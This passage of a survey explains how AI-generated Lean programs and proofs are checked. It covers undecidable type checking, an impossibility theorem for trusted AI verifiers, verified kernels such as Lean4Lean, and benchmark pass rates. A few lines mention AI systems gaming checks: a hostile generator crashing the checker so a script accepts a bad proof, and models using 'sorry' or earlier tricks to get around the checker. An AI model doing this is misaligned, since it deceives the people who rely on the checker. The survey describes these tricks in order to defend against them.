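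This works only if the receiver treats a timeout as a rejection. Suppose a script runs the checker and looks for error messages in its output. If the operating system kills the checker for using too much memory, there may be no error message, and the script might accept the proof. A hostile generator could cause this by submitting a proof like `Om`. The script should accept a proof only if the checker reports success.

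Endless computations don't make Lean's rules unsound. Carneiro proved the rules consistent by interpreting types as sets and propositions as sets with at most one element. The proof assumes that a strong form of set theory is consistent, but not that every computation ends.

### Decidable but far too slow

Even when checking is decidable, it may take longer than anyone can wait. Van den Berg and den Besten give an example with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast:

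> A(0, n) = n + 1
>
> A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
>
> A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The question is whether `rfl` proves this equality:

> A(3, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3) = A(4, 3)

The two sides are equal because they compute to the same number. But most type checkers would try to calculate that number, which is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, minus 3. The exponent alone has 19,729 decimal digits, and the result would take about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ digits to write in binary, so the calculation would not finish within the lifetime of the universe.

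A person can prove the same equality in a few lines. The third equation gives A(4, 3) = A(3, A(4, 2)), so it is enough to show that A(4, 2) = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3. A short induction proves that A(3, n) = 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 for every n. A(4, 1) is 65,533, so A(4, 2) = A(3, 65,533) = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3.

Richard Statman proved that equality in the typed lambda calculus, a much simpler language than Lean, is not elementary recursive. No tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, bounds the worst-case time needed for terms of length n. Van den Berg and den Besten also quote Herman Geuvers and Freek Wiedijk's observation that type correctness is "in practice only semi-decidable". A correct term usually passes in reasonable time, but the checker can run indefinitely on an incorrect one.

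Ordinary Lean developments have a milder version of this problem. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes how a simple-looking equality check can unfold definition after definition and set off a large computation. Mathlib's maintainers mark some definitions as irreducible, which stops the checker from unfolding them. They also wrote a macro that puts certain frequently used structures into a fully computed form in advance. The macro's first version reduced type-checking time by 5% and halved the compilation time of many files.

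### Making checking decidable or fast

One remedy is to restrict what programs may do with proofs. Carneiro's argument needs a function that inspects accessibility proofs to compute a number, and Abel and Coquand's term needs a cast along an equality proof. Strict propositions allow neither by default, which keeps type checking decidable.

The other remedy is to put the missing equality steps into the term. Van den Berg and den Besten credit Geuvers and Wiedijk with the idea of such explicit conversions, and make every conversion explicit, so their theory has no definitional equality. Lean's checker automatically replaces `(fun x => t) a` with `t` after substituting `a` for `x`. In their theory, the term has to contain a constant, `betaconv`, that proves this step as a propositional equality. The term must use that equality explicitly to move from one type to another.

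The checker no longer has to compute or search. At most one rule can produce any given judgement, so the form of the term determines which rule to apply. The checker checks each part of the term and compares types symbol by symbol. Van den Berg and den Besten prove that this takes at most quadratic time in the length of the input.

With such a bound, a checker can correctly reject a judgement that times out, because every valid judgement passes within the bound. In Lean, by contrast, a term that times out may still be valid.

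This makes terms longer. Even `2 + 2 = 4`, which Lean checks with `rfl`, needs a written justification for every step. Writing these would be tedious for a person, but a generator or an elaborator could produce them automatically. A short proof can still replace a long calculation. A record of the full Ackermann calculation would be too long to store, but the generator could instead submit the few-line argument about the function, with its equality steps filled in.

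The theory is also weaker than the usual ones. Van den Berg and den Besten claim it is strong enough for all of constructive mathematics, but leave a detailed verification to others.

### An impossibility result for trusted AI systems

Undecidability also appears in a broader argument about AI systems that verify programs without necessarily supplying proofs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that such a system can't be safe and trusted and also match humans at the task. They define these terms strictly:

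- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system `A` takes a program as input and outputs whether that program stops on every input. `A` always stops and gives the same output for the same input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program `G` that runs `A` on `G` itself. If `A` outputs that `G` always stops, `G` loops forever. Otherwise, `G` stops immediately.

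If `A` answered that `G` always stops, the answer would be false. A safe `A` therefore never gives that answer, so `G` does stop. Anyone who assumes that `A` is safe can follow this short proof, but `A` can never give the correct answer, so by the definition above it is not an AGI.

A 2026 version, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It extends the result to other properties that meet the conditions of Rice's theorem, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. It also covers questions with a time limit. For some programs, a person can give a short proof that the program won't stop within T steps, but an accurate, trusted system needs almost T steps to reach any answer.

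The proof is valid, but its definition of matching humans is so strict that a system fails if it misses a single problem. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real deployments may rely on more practical notions of safety and trust. In the later paper, they add that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs may come to call general-purpose AI systems in the self-referential way the proof requires.

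The comparison with humans is also uneven, because a person who proves that `G` stops assumes that `A` is safe, and `A` may not be able to use that assumption. Developers could build a new system that can use it, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same construction would then give a new program that defeats the new system. If `A` is not safe, the person's proof rests on a false assumption.

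The theorem also applies to a generator and a proof checker together, because they certify a program only if the checker accepts a proof. They must therefore fail to certify at least one program that the receiver can prove correct by assuming that Lean is sound. An example is `sortUnless M`, where `M` searches for a contradiction in Lean. A user can instead use `sort`, which returns the same results and has a proof.

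## Machine-checked proofs that type checkers are correct

Relying on a program because a type checker accepted it assumes that the checker follows the typing rules and that the rules never allow a proof of a false proposition. Researchers have tried to prove both assumptions inside proof assistants, so that a machine checks their reasoning too. They have covered most of Rocq's core language and part of Lean's.

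Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, separates three properties of a correct checker:

- Positive soundness: if the checker answers yes, the judgement holds.
- Negative soundness: if the checker answers no, the judgement does not hold.
- Termination: the checker always answers yes or no.

Together they imply completeness, meaning that the checker accepts every valid judgement. Positive soundness is the property that protects the receiver of an untrusted program. However, a checker that never answers is also positively sound, so there must be evidence that a checker accepts real proofs.

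### The limit set by Gödel's second theorem

A consistent theory as strong as Rocq's or Lean's can't prove its own consistency. This doesn't stop Rocq from proving that a checker accepts only what Rocq's rules allow, because that could be true even if the rules were inconsistent. The obstacle is termination. Proofs that a checker terminates rely on normalisation, the property that every well-typed term computes to a final form, and normalisation implies consistency:

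1. Suppose `p` is a proof of `False` that uses no assumptions.
2. By normalisation, `p` computes to a final form, which also has type `False`.
3. Without assumptions to get stuck on, a final form of this type has to begin with one of the type's constructors.
4. `False` has no constructors, so `p` can't exist.

A proof in Rocq that Rocq's own theory is normalising would therefore prove Rocq consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

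Researchers can still prove normalisation for a weaker theory. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (Adjedj et al., 2023), Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner did this in 1997 for the Calculus of Constructions, which is a forerunner of Rocq's theory and lacks inductive types. They proved in Coq that its type checking is decidable and built a small working proof assistant on the verified checker. Barras's 1999 thesis added inductive types and more universes, but its decidability proof assumed normalisation, which apparently nobody has formally proved for that larger theory.

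### MetaCoq's checker for Rocq

MetaCoq, the project behind the verified erasure procedure and now called MetaRocq, covers a theory much closer to the one Rocq uses. Its developers also wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved that it accepts exactly the terms the rules allow. Sozeau (2021), in *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, lists the main results about the rules themselves:

- Confluence: if two orders of computation lead from one term to different results, further computation can bring the results back together.
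- Type preservation: computing a term doesn't change its type.
- Principal types: every well-typed term has a most specific type. This matters because Rocq lets a type in a small universe count as a member of larger ones, so a term can have several types.

The developers take normalisation as an axiom and use it to prove soundness, completeness and termination. If some well-typed term computed forever, the axiom would be false and the theorems would guarantee nothing.

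Carneiro points out that MetaCoq also assumes that Rocq's guard checker is correct. Rocq programmers write recursive functions directly, and the guard checker must check that each recursive call is on a smaller argument. If it accepted a function `f : Nat → False` defined by `f n = f n`, then `f 0` would prove `False`. This is a serious omission because guard checking has caused soundness bugs in the past.

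The verified checker also can't process Rocq's standard library yet. It lacks the rule that makes `fun x => f x` definitionally equal to `f`, and it lacks template polymorphism, which lets one definition of lists work in several universes. Even so, the project has passed 200,000 lines, according to Lennon-Bertrand.

The work also uncovered a bug in Rocq involving strengthening, the principle that removing an unused variable from the context doesn't affect whether two terms are equal. This principle is not obvious, because a derivation may use the variable in an intermediate step even if neither term mentions it.

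### What certifying a conversion checker requires

A conversion checker is the part of a type checker that decides definitional equality. Lennon-Bertrand studied which facts about a type theory are needed to prove a conversion checker correct, and found that much of the proof needs only injectivity. For function types, injectivity means that if `A → B` and `A' → B'` are definitionally equal, then `A` equals `A'` and `B` equals `B'`.

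Suppose this failed, and `Nat → Nat` were definitionally equal to `String → Nat`. By the conversion rule, `fun n => n + 1` would also have type `String → Nat`, so a program could apply it to `"hi"`. That application computes to `"hi" + 1`, which has no type. A conversion checker evaluates terms before comparing them, so it could be comparing ill-typed terms.

Injectivity is hard to prove because two function types may be equal through a long chain of intermediate types. But it does not imply that the theory is consistent, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle. Lennon-Bertrand proved in Rocq that the three properties of a checker need the following:

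| Property of the checker | Facts about the theory that suffice |
|---|---|
| Positive soundness | Injectivity for types |
| Negative soundness | Injectivity for types and terms (for example, if `n + 1` equals `m + 1`, then `n` equals `m`) |
| Termination | Injectivity for types, and normalisation |

A project that can't prove normalisation can therefore still prove that every "yes" is correct.

The results cover a small theory with functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality proofs, an empty type and one universe. Rocq has more universes and is stronger than this theory, so Lennon-Bertrand could prove normalisation rather than assume it. The work added about 10,000 lines to the formalization from *Martin-Löf à la Coq*.

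Lennon-Bertrand verified two algorithms for comparing terms. The first keeps track of types. To compare a variable `x` of type `Nat → Nat` with itself, it applies both sides to a new variable `y` and compares `x y` with `x y`. The second, which is closer to what Rocq and Lean do, ignores types and accepts `x` as equal to itself immediately.

Neither covers proof irrelevance, which an algorithm can't apply without knowing which terms are proofs. Lean's kernel works out the types when an untyped comparison fails. Lennon-Bertrand expects the approach to extend to Lean, Rocq and Agda, but nobody has shown this for Lean's full rules.

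In 2025, no dependently typed proof assistant yet had a fully certified kernel. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic, already had one, called Candle.

### Lean4Lean

MetaCoq's verified checker doesn't yet support every feature of Rocq. With Lean4Lean, Carneiro first wrote a checker that handles nearly everything in Lean, and then began to prove it correct. It is written in Lean and follows the official C++ kernel closely. Carneiro used it to check Lean's own library, the extended standard library Batteries, and all of Mathlib. He timed both checkers on the same computer, without parallel processing:

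| Library | Time with Lean4Lean | Time with the C++ kernel | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, including the two libraries below | 58.8 minutes | 44.5 minutes | about 30% |
| Batteries | 45.7 seconds | 32.5 seconds | about 40% |
| Lean's own library | 44.6 seconds | 37.0 seconds | about 20% |

So a receiver can check a submission again with Lean4Lean for about a third more time than the official kernel needs.

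Lean4Lean is stricter than the official kernel in two ways. Both kernels use fast built-in arithmetic instead of counting up one at a time, but Lean4Lean first checks that functions such as `Nat.add` have the expected definitions. The official kernel doesn't, although exploiting this would require replacing Lean's basic library. Lean4Lean also leaves out `reduceBool`, which lets the kernel run compiled code and accept the result. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design" because `implemented_by` can make the compiled code differ from the definition that the kernel checks.

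When Lennon-Bertrand reviewed the project in 2025, it had a formal description of Lean's rules but no proof connecting them to the checker. In the version published in 2026, Carneiro had verified the main body of the type checker. The proof rests on four functions that the others call:

- One function compares two terms. If it returns `true`, they are definitionally equal.
- Two functions compute a term until its outermost form is clear. The result is definitionally equal to the original term.
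- One function infers a term's type. If it returns a type, the term has that type.

All four guarantees concern the answers that the functions return. Lean4Lean gives up after a fixed number of nested calls, so the proof doesn't need normalisation, which Lean's theory lacks. The proof also doesn't establish completeness, which is impossible because Lean's equality is undecidable.

Large parts remain unverified. Carneiro thinks the most significant gap is the code that adds new definitions and theorems to Lean's environment, since nobody can use the kernel without it. The proofs also leave out inductive types, though the checker supports them. Numbers, lists and "and" are all inductive types in Lean, so the theorem doesn't even cover the sorting function yet.

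The correctness proof also depends on some unproved facts about the rules. One is unique typing:

> If Γ ⊢ e : A and Γ ⊢ e : B, then Γ ⊢ A ≡ B.

Carneiro's 2019 thesis included a proof of unique typing, but he later found an error in it. In Lean, typing depends on definitional equality through the conversion rule, and definitional equality depends on typing through proof irrelevance. To break this circle, the thesis sorted typing derivations into numbered levels. The error was assuming that substituting a term from level j into one from level i gives a result at level max(i, j), when it may be at level i + j. Carneiro still believes that unique typing holds, but now lists it as a conjecture, along with injectivity. MetaCoq avoids the circle because its definitional equality doesn't refer to types.

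### A bug found through a failed proof

While verifying Lean4Lean, Carneiro got stuck on a function that looks up whether an expression contains variables that still need values. Lean stores this information in a fixed number of bits attached to each expression, so the kernel doesn't have to search the whole expression. He asked what would happen if an expression were nested so deeply that the information no longer fit in those bits.

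Lean checked for this, but the check only printed an error message and continued with the default value 0. A value of 0 means that the expression contains no variables, so the kernel would skip work it needed to do.

Carneiro used this to prove something false. He took a universe-level variable `u` and applied "maximum with 0", which leaves its value unchanged, 2²⁴ times. Lean then treated the resulting expression as having no variable in it, so it came out equal to the same expression built from another variable, `v`. It follows that `Prop` equals `Type`. That would make `Bool` a proposition, and proof irrelevance would then make `true` equal to `false`.

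Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash at this point. This protects users but leaves a problem in the correctness proof. Lean can still prove from the function's visible definition that the stored number is always below 2²⁰, but the number it is supposed to represent can be larger. Carneiro's proof assumes that the two numbers always agree. They can't differ when the program runs, but the assumption is unsound within Lean's logic, so even the finished part of the verification still depends on a false assumption.

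### Are Lean's rules consistent?

A verified checker would be useless if Lean's rules themselves allowed a proof of `False`. In his 2019 thesis, Carneiro proved that they don't, provided that ZFC set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, is consistent with an added axiom for each natural number n saying that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual operations, such as taking all subsets of a set, cannot produce a set of that size from smaller ones. The sets built below that size are closed under these operations, so they can represent one of Lean's universes, which has to contain the function types built from its own members. Lean has infinitely many universes, but any one proof uses only finitely many, so a finite number of inaccessible cardinals is enough for each proof.

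Under this interpretation, `False` is the empty set, so a Lean proof of `False` would give an element of the empty set, a contradiction in set theory. This is a relative consistency proof. It shows that Lean is consistent if the set theory is, and mathematicians have studied set theory for much longer. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove this result without assuming something at least as strong as its own consistency. The interpretation doesn't depend on the faulty proof of unique typing.

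The 2019 proof was about Lean 3, and people had to check it by hand. Lean 4 added nested inductive types to the kernel, along with a rule that makes a record definitionally equal to one rebuilt from its fields, so the old proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4. Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 thesis covers some of the changes, and Carneiro believes the rule for records is harmless. As of January 2026, nobody had formalized the soundness proof, according to the POPL talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), but Carneiro plans to do so.

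### From the verified checker to the official kernel

None of these theorems is about the C++ kernel that Lean users normally run. Lean4Lean does the same things in the same order as that kernel, so Carneiro hopes that verifying it will also give strong evidence that the C++ code is correct. But the similarity makes Lean4Lean less useful as an independent check. According to its page in Lean's package index, it "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the official kernel.

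A 2026 soundness bug in the official Lean kernel came from a missing check on nested inductive types. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the bug also affected Lean4Lean. Carneiro's proofs could not have ruled it out because they don't yet cover inductive types.

Even a complete proof would apply only to Lean4Lean's source code and Carneiro's description of the rules. To run the checker, a user also has to trust Lean's compiler and the computer. The official kernel checks the proofs about Lean4Lean, so a bug in the kernel could in principle let a faulty correctness proof through. De Bruijn advised seeking confirmation from somebody else, and a checker with separately written code could provide it by rechecking those proofs.

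## Experiments on how often AI systems produce programs that pass

A checker protects the receiver by rejecting faulty submissions, but it is only useful if the AI system can produce submissions that pass. Researchers measure how often it does so with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the system produces a submission the checker accepts.

Pass rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Some researchers give the system a specification and ask for a program and a proof, some also supply the program and ask only for the proof, and some supply a description in English and ask for all three. They also allow different numbers of attempts per task, from one to more than a hundred.

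A pass rate measures the generator's ability on a particular set of tasks. It is not evidence that the checker is sound or that the specifications are good, because a checker that accepted false proofs or specifications that were too weak would also raise the pass rate. A low pass rate wastes some of the receiver's time but doesn't weaken the guarantee for the programs that pass. If a generator fails on 95 tasks out of 100, the five accepted programs still meet their specifications.

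### The 2025 baselines

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents 189 small programming tasks in Lean. Each has an English description, a program, a specification and a set of tests. The median program is nine lines long. One task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array. Its specification requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before `k` unchanged and the later ones moved one place to the left.

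Ye and colleagues tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs. With one attempt per task, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the correctness theorems. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to prove theorems, proved 11.2% of them. With 64 rounds of feedback from Lean, the best proof rate rose to 20.1%.

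*CLEVER* (2025) adapts 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, to Lean. Given an English description, the AI system must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference, so it gains nothing by writing an easy specification. Later researchers have tried only parts of this task, according to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, so most scores on CLEVER are for proofs alone.

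Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected a much larger set of 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Vericoding is their word for generating verified code from a formal specification. They used the 10,868 specifications that passed their quality checks. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires every digit of the result to be 0 or 1 and the result's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values.

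The models received the specification and had to write the program and proof together. They had five attempts, or ten for the big-number tasks, and saw the error messages from each failed attempt. A script also looked for known ways around the checker, such as `sorry`, and for tricks that models had used in earlier runs. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding an English description made no significant difference.

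These three rates come from different sets of tasks. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks, 4,006 come from a collection that has no Dafny or Verus version. Rates also varied within Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives original results of 44.2% for programs translated from a Verus benchmark, 25.4% for Verina, and 12.9% for big-number arithmetic. For the last figure, a task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it.

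### Splitting a goal into lemmas

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to prove programs correct in Lean. The model receives a program and its specification and only has to write the proof.

Their running example takes a list of integers in which one number occurs once and every other number occurs twice. The program returns the number that occurs once. A helper function, `filterlist x nums`, collects all the copies of `x` in the list `nums`. The program goes through the list and returns the first `x` for which the helper finds exactly one copy. To prove this correct, the system works as follows:

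1. **Propose lemmas.** The model writes several lemmas, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and a proof of the goal that uses all of them.
2. **Check that they are enough.** Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the goal. If they don't, the system discards them.
3. **Look for false lemmas.** A false lemma can imply anything, so step 2 would not catch it. The system tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and discards the whole set if it finds a counterexample.
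4. **Split again.** The system picks the most complex lemma still unproved and repeats the first three steps on it. It stops after 128 rounds, or earlier if another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open.
5. **Prove the lemmas.** The model writes a proof of each remaining lemma. If Lean rejects it, the model gets the error message and the unproved goal, and edits the proof. It can do this up to 128 times.
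6. **Reassemble.** Lean has already checked that the lemmas imply the goal. Once every lemma has a proof, no `sorry` remains, and Lean can check the whole file.

Li and colleagues measure complexity by counting operators, such as "and", "for all" or a call to a list function. They score a split of a goal G with this formula:

> r = max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0)

Here d(G) is the number of operators in the goal, and d̄ is a smoothed version of the largest number of operators in any lemma. The example goal has 18 operators, so a split into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators scores roughly 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. A split that fails step 2 or 3 scores zero. The researchers used this score to train the model and to rank splits at inference time.

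The finished proof of the example has six lemmas and more than 130 lines. The first lemma shows that the length of the list `filterlist x nums` equals `nums.count x`, the number of times `x` occurs in `nums`. This connects the program's helper to `count`, which Lean's library has many theorems about. Another lemma proves that some number in the list occurs exactly once, and an induction over the list proves that the program finds such a number. The fourth lemma combines these facts to show that the result occurs once. The last two prove that no other number occurs once, so every other number occurs twice.

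Most of the difficulty is in finding good lemmas. Depending on the benchmark, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits in step 2, and random testing found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 427 tasks, which were all of Verina and CLEVER and the 77 classical algorithms in the AlgoVeri benchmark. CLEVER and AlgoVeri came without programs, so GPT-5.2 wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand. A proof counted only if it used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The system proved 62.0% of the tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best of the other systems they tested.

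This comparison favours Goedel-Code-Prover, because it could use more computing time. The other systems had 128 attempts at each proof, usually without feedback, while Goedel-Code-Prover had up to 32 separate runs, each with many rounds of correction. On Verina, it proved 29.1% of the tasks with one run and 68.8% with 32. But splitting goals into lemmas also helped models with no special training. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro split the goals first.

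AlgoVeri states the same requirements in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so it compares the languages more fairly than the vericoding benchmark does. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of its tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny and Verus rely on an automatic solver for much of the proof, and the receiver has to trust that solver, as with F\*. Goedel-Code-Prover reached 62.3% in Lean, so a generator that searches hard enough can make up for the lack of such a solver.

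### Why proving programs differs from proving mathematics

Systems that do well on mathematics have often done badly on programs. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 92.6% for Goedel Prover V2 on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts per problem. On Verina, Goedel Prover V2 and three similar systems proved between 15.9% and 24.3% of the tasks with 128 attempts. Goedel Prover V2's results on Verina levelled off well before 1,024 attempts.

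Li and colleagues give three reasons for the gap:

- **Models have read few explanations of such proofs.** Textbooks and online discussions explain how to prove mathematical theorems, and models learn from them how to break a proof into steps. Almost nobody writes in this way about why a particular program meets its specification.
- **Each program defines new concepts.** Mathematicians share a vocabulary of numbers, groups and so on, and Lean's library contains thousands of theorems about them. It has none about `filterlist`, so the generator has to prove even basic facts about it.
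- **The proofs use different tactics.** Many mathematical proofs need algebra and inequalities. Proofs about programs more often need induction over lists, case analysis, and reasoning about machine integers.

### Planning the program and proof together

When the generator also writes the program, it can choose one that is easy to prove correct. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, illustrate this with a function that finds the largest number in a nonempty list. In Lean, two versions could look like this:

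```lean
def listMax : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | [x] => x
  | x :: y :: rest => max x (listMax (y :: rest))

def listMax' : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: rest => rest.foldl max x
```

The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. For `listMax`, a proof by induction follows the program case by case. The second version is shorter and uses `foldl` to go through the list while keeping track of the largest number so far, starting with `x`. Because that number can change, induction does not work on a statement about `x` alone. The generator has to produce a more general lemma that covers every possible starting value, although the specification does not include a starting value.

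Most systems write the program first and discover such problems when the proof fails. P³ instead makes the model outline several programs with their proofs, including the lemmas each would need. The model picks the outline whose proof looks easiest, then writes the program and its proof. If it later needs a lemma or algorithm that is not in the outline, it makes a new outline.

Each AI system received a formal specification and an English instruction about which algorithm to use or how fast the program should be. The researchers added the instructions because systems sometimes met the specification with impractical programs, such as ones that take exponential time. A task counted as solved if Lean accepted the program and proof and the program followed the instruction. Each system had one run per task, with limits of $30 and three hours.

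P³ did better than both alternatives with all four models on all three benchmarks. These are the best results on each:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Lean tools only | Program first, then proof | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.0% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |

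Lean4Commit0 is a new benchmark based on 108 real software libraries, mostly in Python. Each task covers several functions from one library, and many of the specifications describe how those functions must work together. For example, the library Fabric stores settings at different levels of priority. If a program sets the same key at a low level and then at a higher one, looking up the key must return the higher-level value. A proof of this has to cover both the functions that set values and those that look them up.

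On this benchmark, P³ leads by five libraries with Claude Opus 4.7, 24 to 19, but each task was run only once, so some of that lead could be luck. The consistent lead across models is better evidence. The researchers also tried letting Claude plan the program but not the proof. That version solved only 13.9% of the library tasks, so the planning seems to help because it includes the proof.

### Starting from a description in English

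Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured every stage on the same 1,006 competitive-programming problems. The programs are in Rust, and Verus checks the proofs. They tested ten models with one attempt per problem. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result:

| What the model received | What it had to write | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English description | Program | 97.5% |
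| Specification | Program | 77.4% |
| Description and specification | Program | 84.5% |
| English description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and program | Proof | 13.8% |
| English description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% |

Programs had to pass a large set of tests, and specifications had to agree with a reference that human experts had reviewed. Verus had to accept the proofs when run with an option that forbids unproved assumptions.

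Surprisingly, adding a formal specification to the English description made the programs worse. Models often copied specification-only types into the program, where Rust doesn't accept them. Multiplying the separate success rates for specifications, programs and proofs gives 7.7%, which is close to the success rate for the full task, so weak proofs and specifications account for most of the failures.

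The success rate from a single attempt also understates what a generator can do with feedback. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 found a proof for 20.5% with ten independent attempts, and for 48.5% when it received the error messages and could repair the same proof up to ten times.

### The best results by October 2026

Ganguly and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University, built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which they did not train further. EasyProver receives a program and a specification, and an AI agent works on the proof. The agent can hand lemmas or alternative approaches to other agents, which work separately and report back. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. The agents can't change the theorem statement, and a separate tool checks that the final proof contains no `sorry` and uses only permitted axioms.

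This table compares results for the proof stage, where the system already has the program. Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, two companies that develop AI provers, reported their own figures, which are taken here from Ganguly and colleagues.

| System | Verina | CLEVER | AlgoVeri | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt (2025) | 4.9% | – | – | Proofs |
| Best general-purpose models, 128 attempts | 19.6% | 23.6% | 18.2% | Proofs |
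| Goedel-Code-Prover, up to 32 runs | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% | Proofs |
| Harmonic (company figure) | 84.7% | – | – | Proofs |
| Harmonic (company figure) | 96.8% | – | – | Proofs or refutations |
| Logical Intelligence (company figure) | 100% | – | – | Company's reported score |
| EasyProver, one run | 100% | 79.0% of 143 tasks | 100% | Proofs or refutations |

A refutation proves that the program does not meet the specification, which is useful but doesn't give the user a working program. Harmonic's figures correspond to 160 proofs and 23 refutations. Li and colleagues also refuted 23 Verina tasks with Goedel-Code-Prover, so EasyProver's perfect score probably includes a similar number of refutations.

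Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 without the rest of EasyProver, so their results don't show how much the agents contribute. They also can't rule out that Fable 5's training data included solutions to some competition problems. That would make its scores less impressive, but the proofs would still be valid.

Since these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one called AEGIS. An AI agent wrote Rust programs for problems from the website LeetCode, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The researchers kept the 2,045 programs whose Rust and Lean versions both passed all the tests. Another agent then wrote theorem statements about these programs.

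These programs are closer to ordinary software than Verina's. A 32-bit number in Rust has an upper limit, unlike Lean's natural numbers, so an addition in the translated program returns either a number or a failure, and the proof has to show that it never fails. The proofs must also deal with loops, changes to arrays, and positions outside an array's bounds.

Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that specified a program's full contract. The researchers had used random testing to remove false statements, but it may have missed some, so the unproved statements may not all be provable.

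These experiments use Lean, Dafny and Verus. For Rocq, Li and colleagues describe a related system, Quarry, which also splits proofs into lemmas and ranks the splits by how likely an automatic prover is to finish them. The CertiRocq proof and the Microsoft group's work in F\* show that AI systems can complete large proofs in those languages too. Neither provides a pass rate, because they are finished projects rather than tests on a fixed set of tasks.

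### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

The usual coding benchmarks run a model's program on a set of tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that this is no longer enough. Models now pass nearly all the tests on some benchmarks, and a program that passes may still be wrong. Suppose a bug affects one input in 10,000. The probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is

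> (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

Better tests can catch more bugs, but a finite set of tests can't cover infinitely many inputs. Java's standard binary search had a bug for nearly a decade because it calculated the midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. For very large arrays, the sum overflowed, and nobody had tested arrays that large.

Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specifications from Verina to see how many of its programs would pass their tests but remain unproved. The model wrote a program for each specification, then had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. Of the 189 programs, 142 passed the tests. Claude proved 29 of these correct and none wrong, which left 113 without a proof either way.

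Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 113 programs are probably correct, and that a stronger prover would settle more of them. EasyProver's results support the claim about stronger provers, though it worked on given programs instead of writing its own. The 113 programs are therefore mainly evidence of how weak the prover was, not of how many errors the tests missed. The case for proofs rests on the limits of testing, which better provers don't change. Amrollahi and colleagues would keep tests, but want benchmarks to include some tasks that require proofs.

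They also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of problems in open-source Python projects. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's tests. One bug was in a function in the mathematics library SymPy that lists the derangements of a list, which are the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so it accepted `[1, 0]` as a derangement of itself.

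The Lean specification requires every rearrangement that the function accepts to be a derangement, meaning that it differs from the original list in every position. The corrected code satisfies this requirement and the faulty code does not, but a function that rejected every rearrangement would also satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately chose this weak specification because they only wanted to distinguish the faulty code from its correction. A user who needed the derangements would need a stronger one.

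## Audits of whether the specification says what was meant

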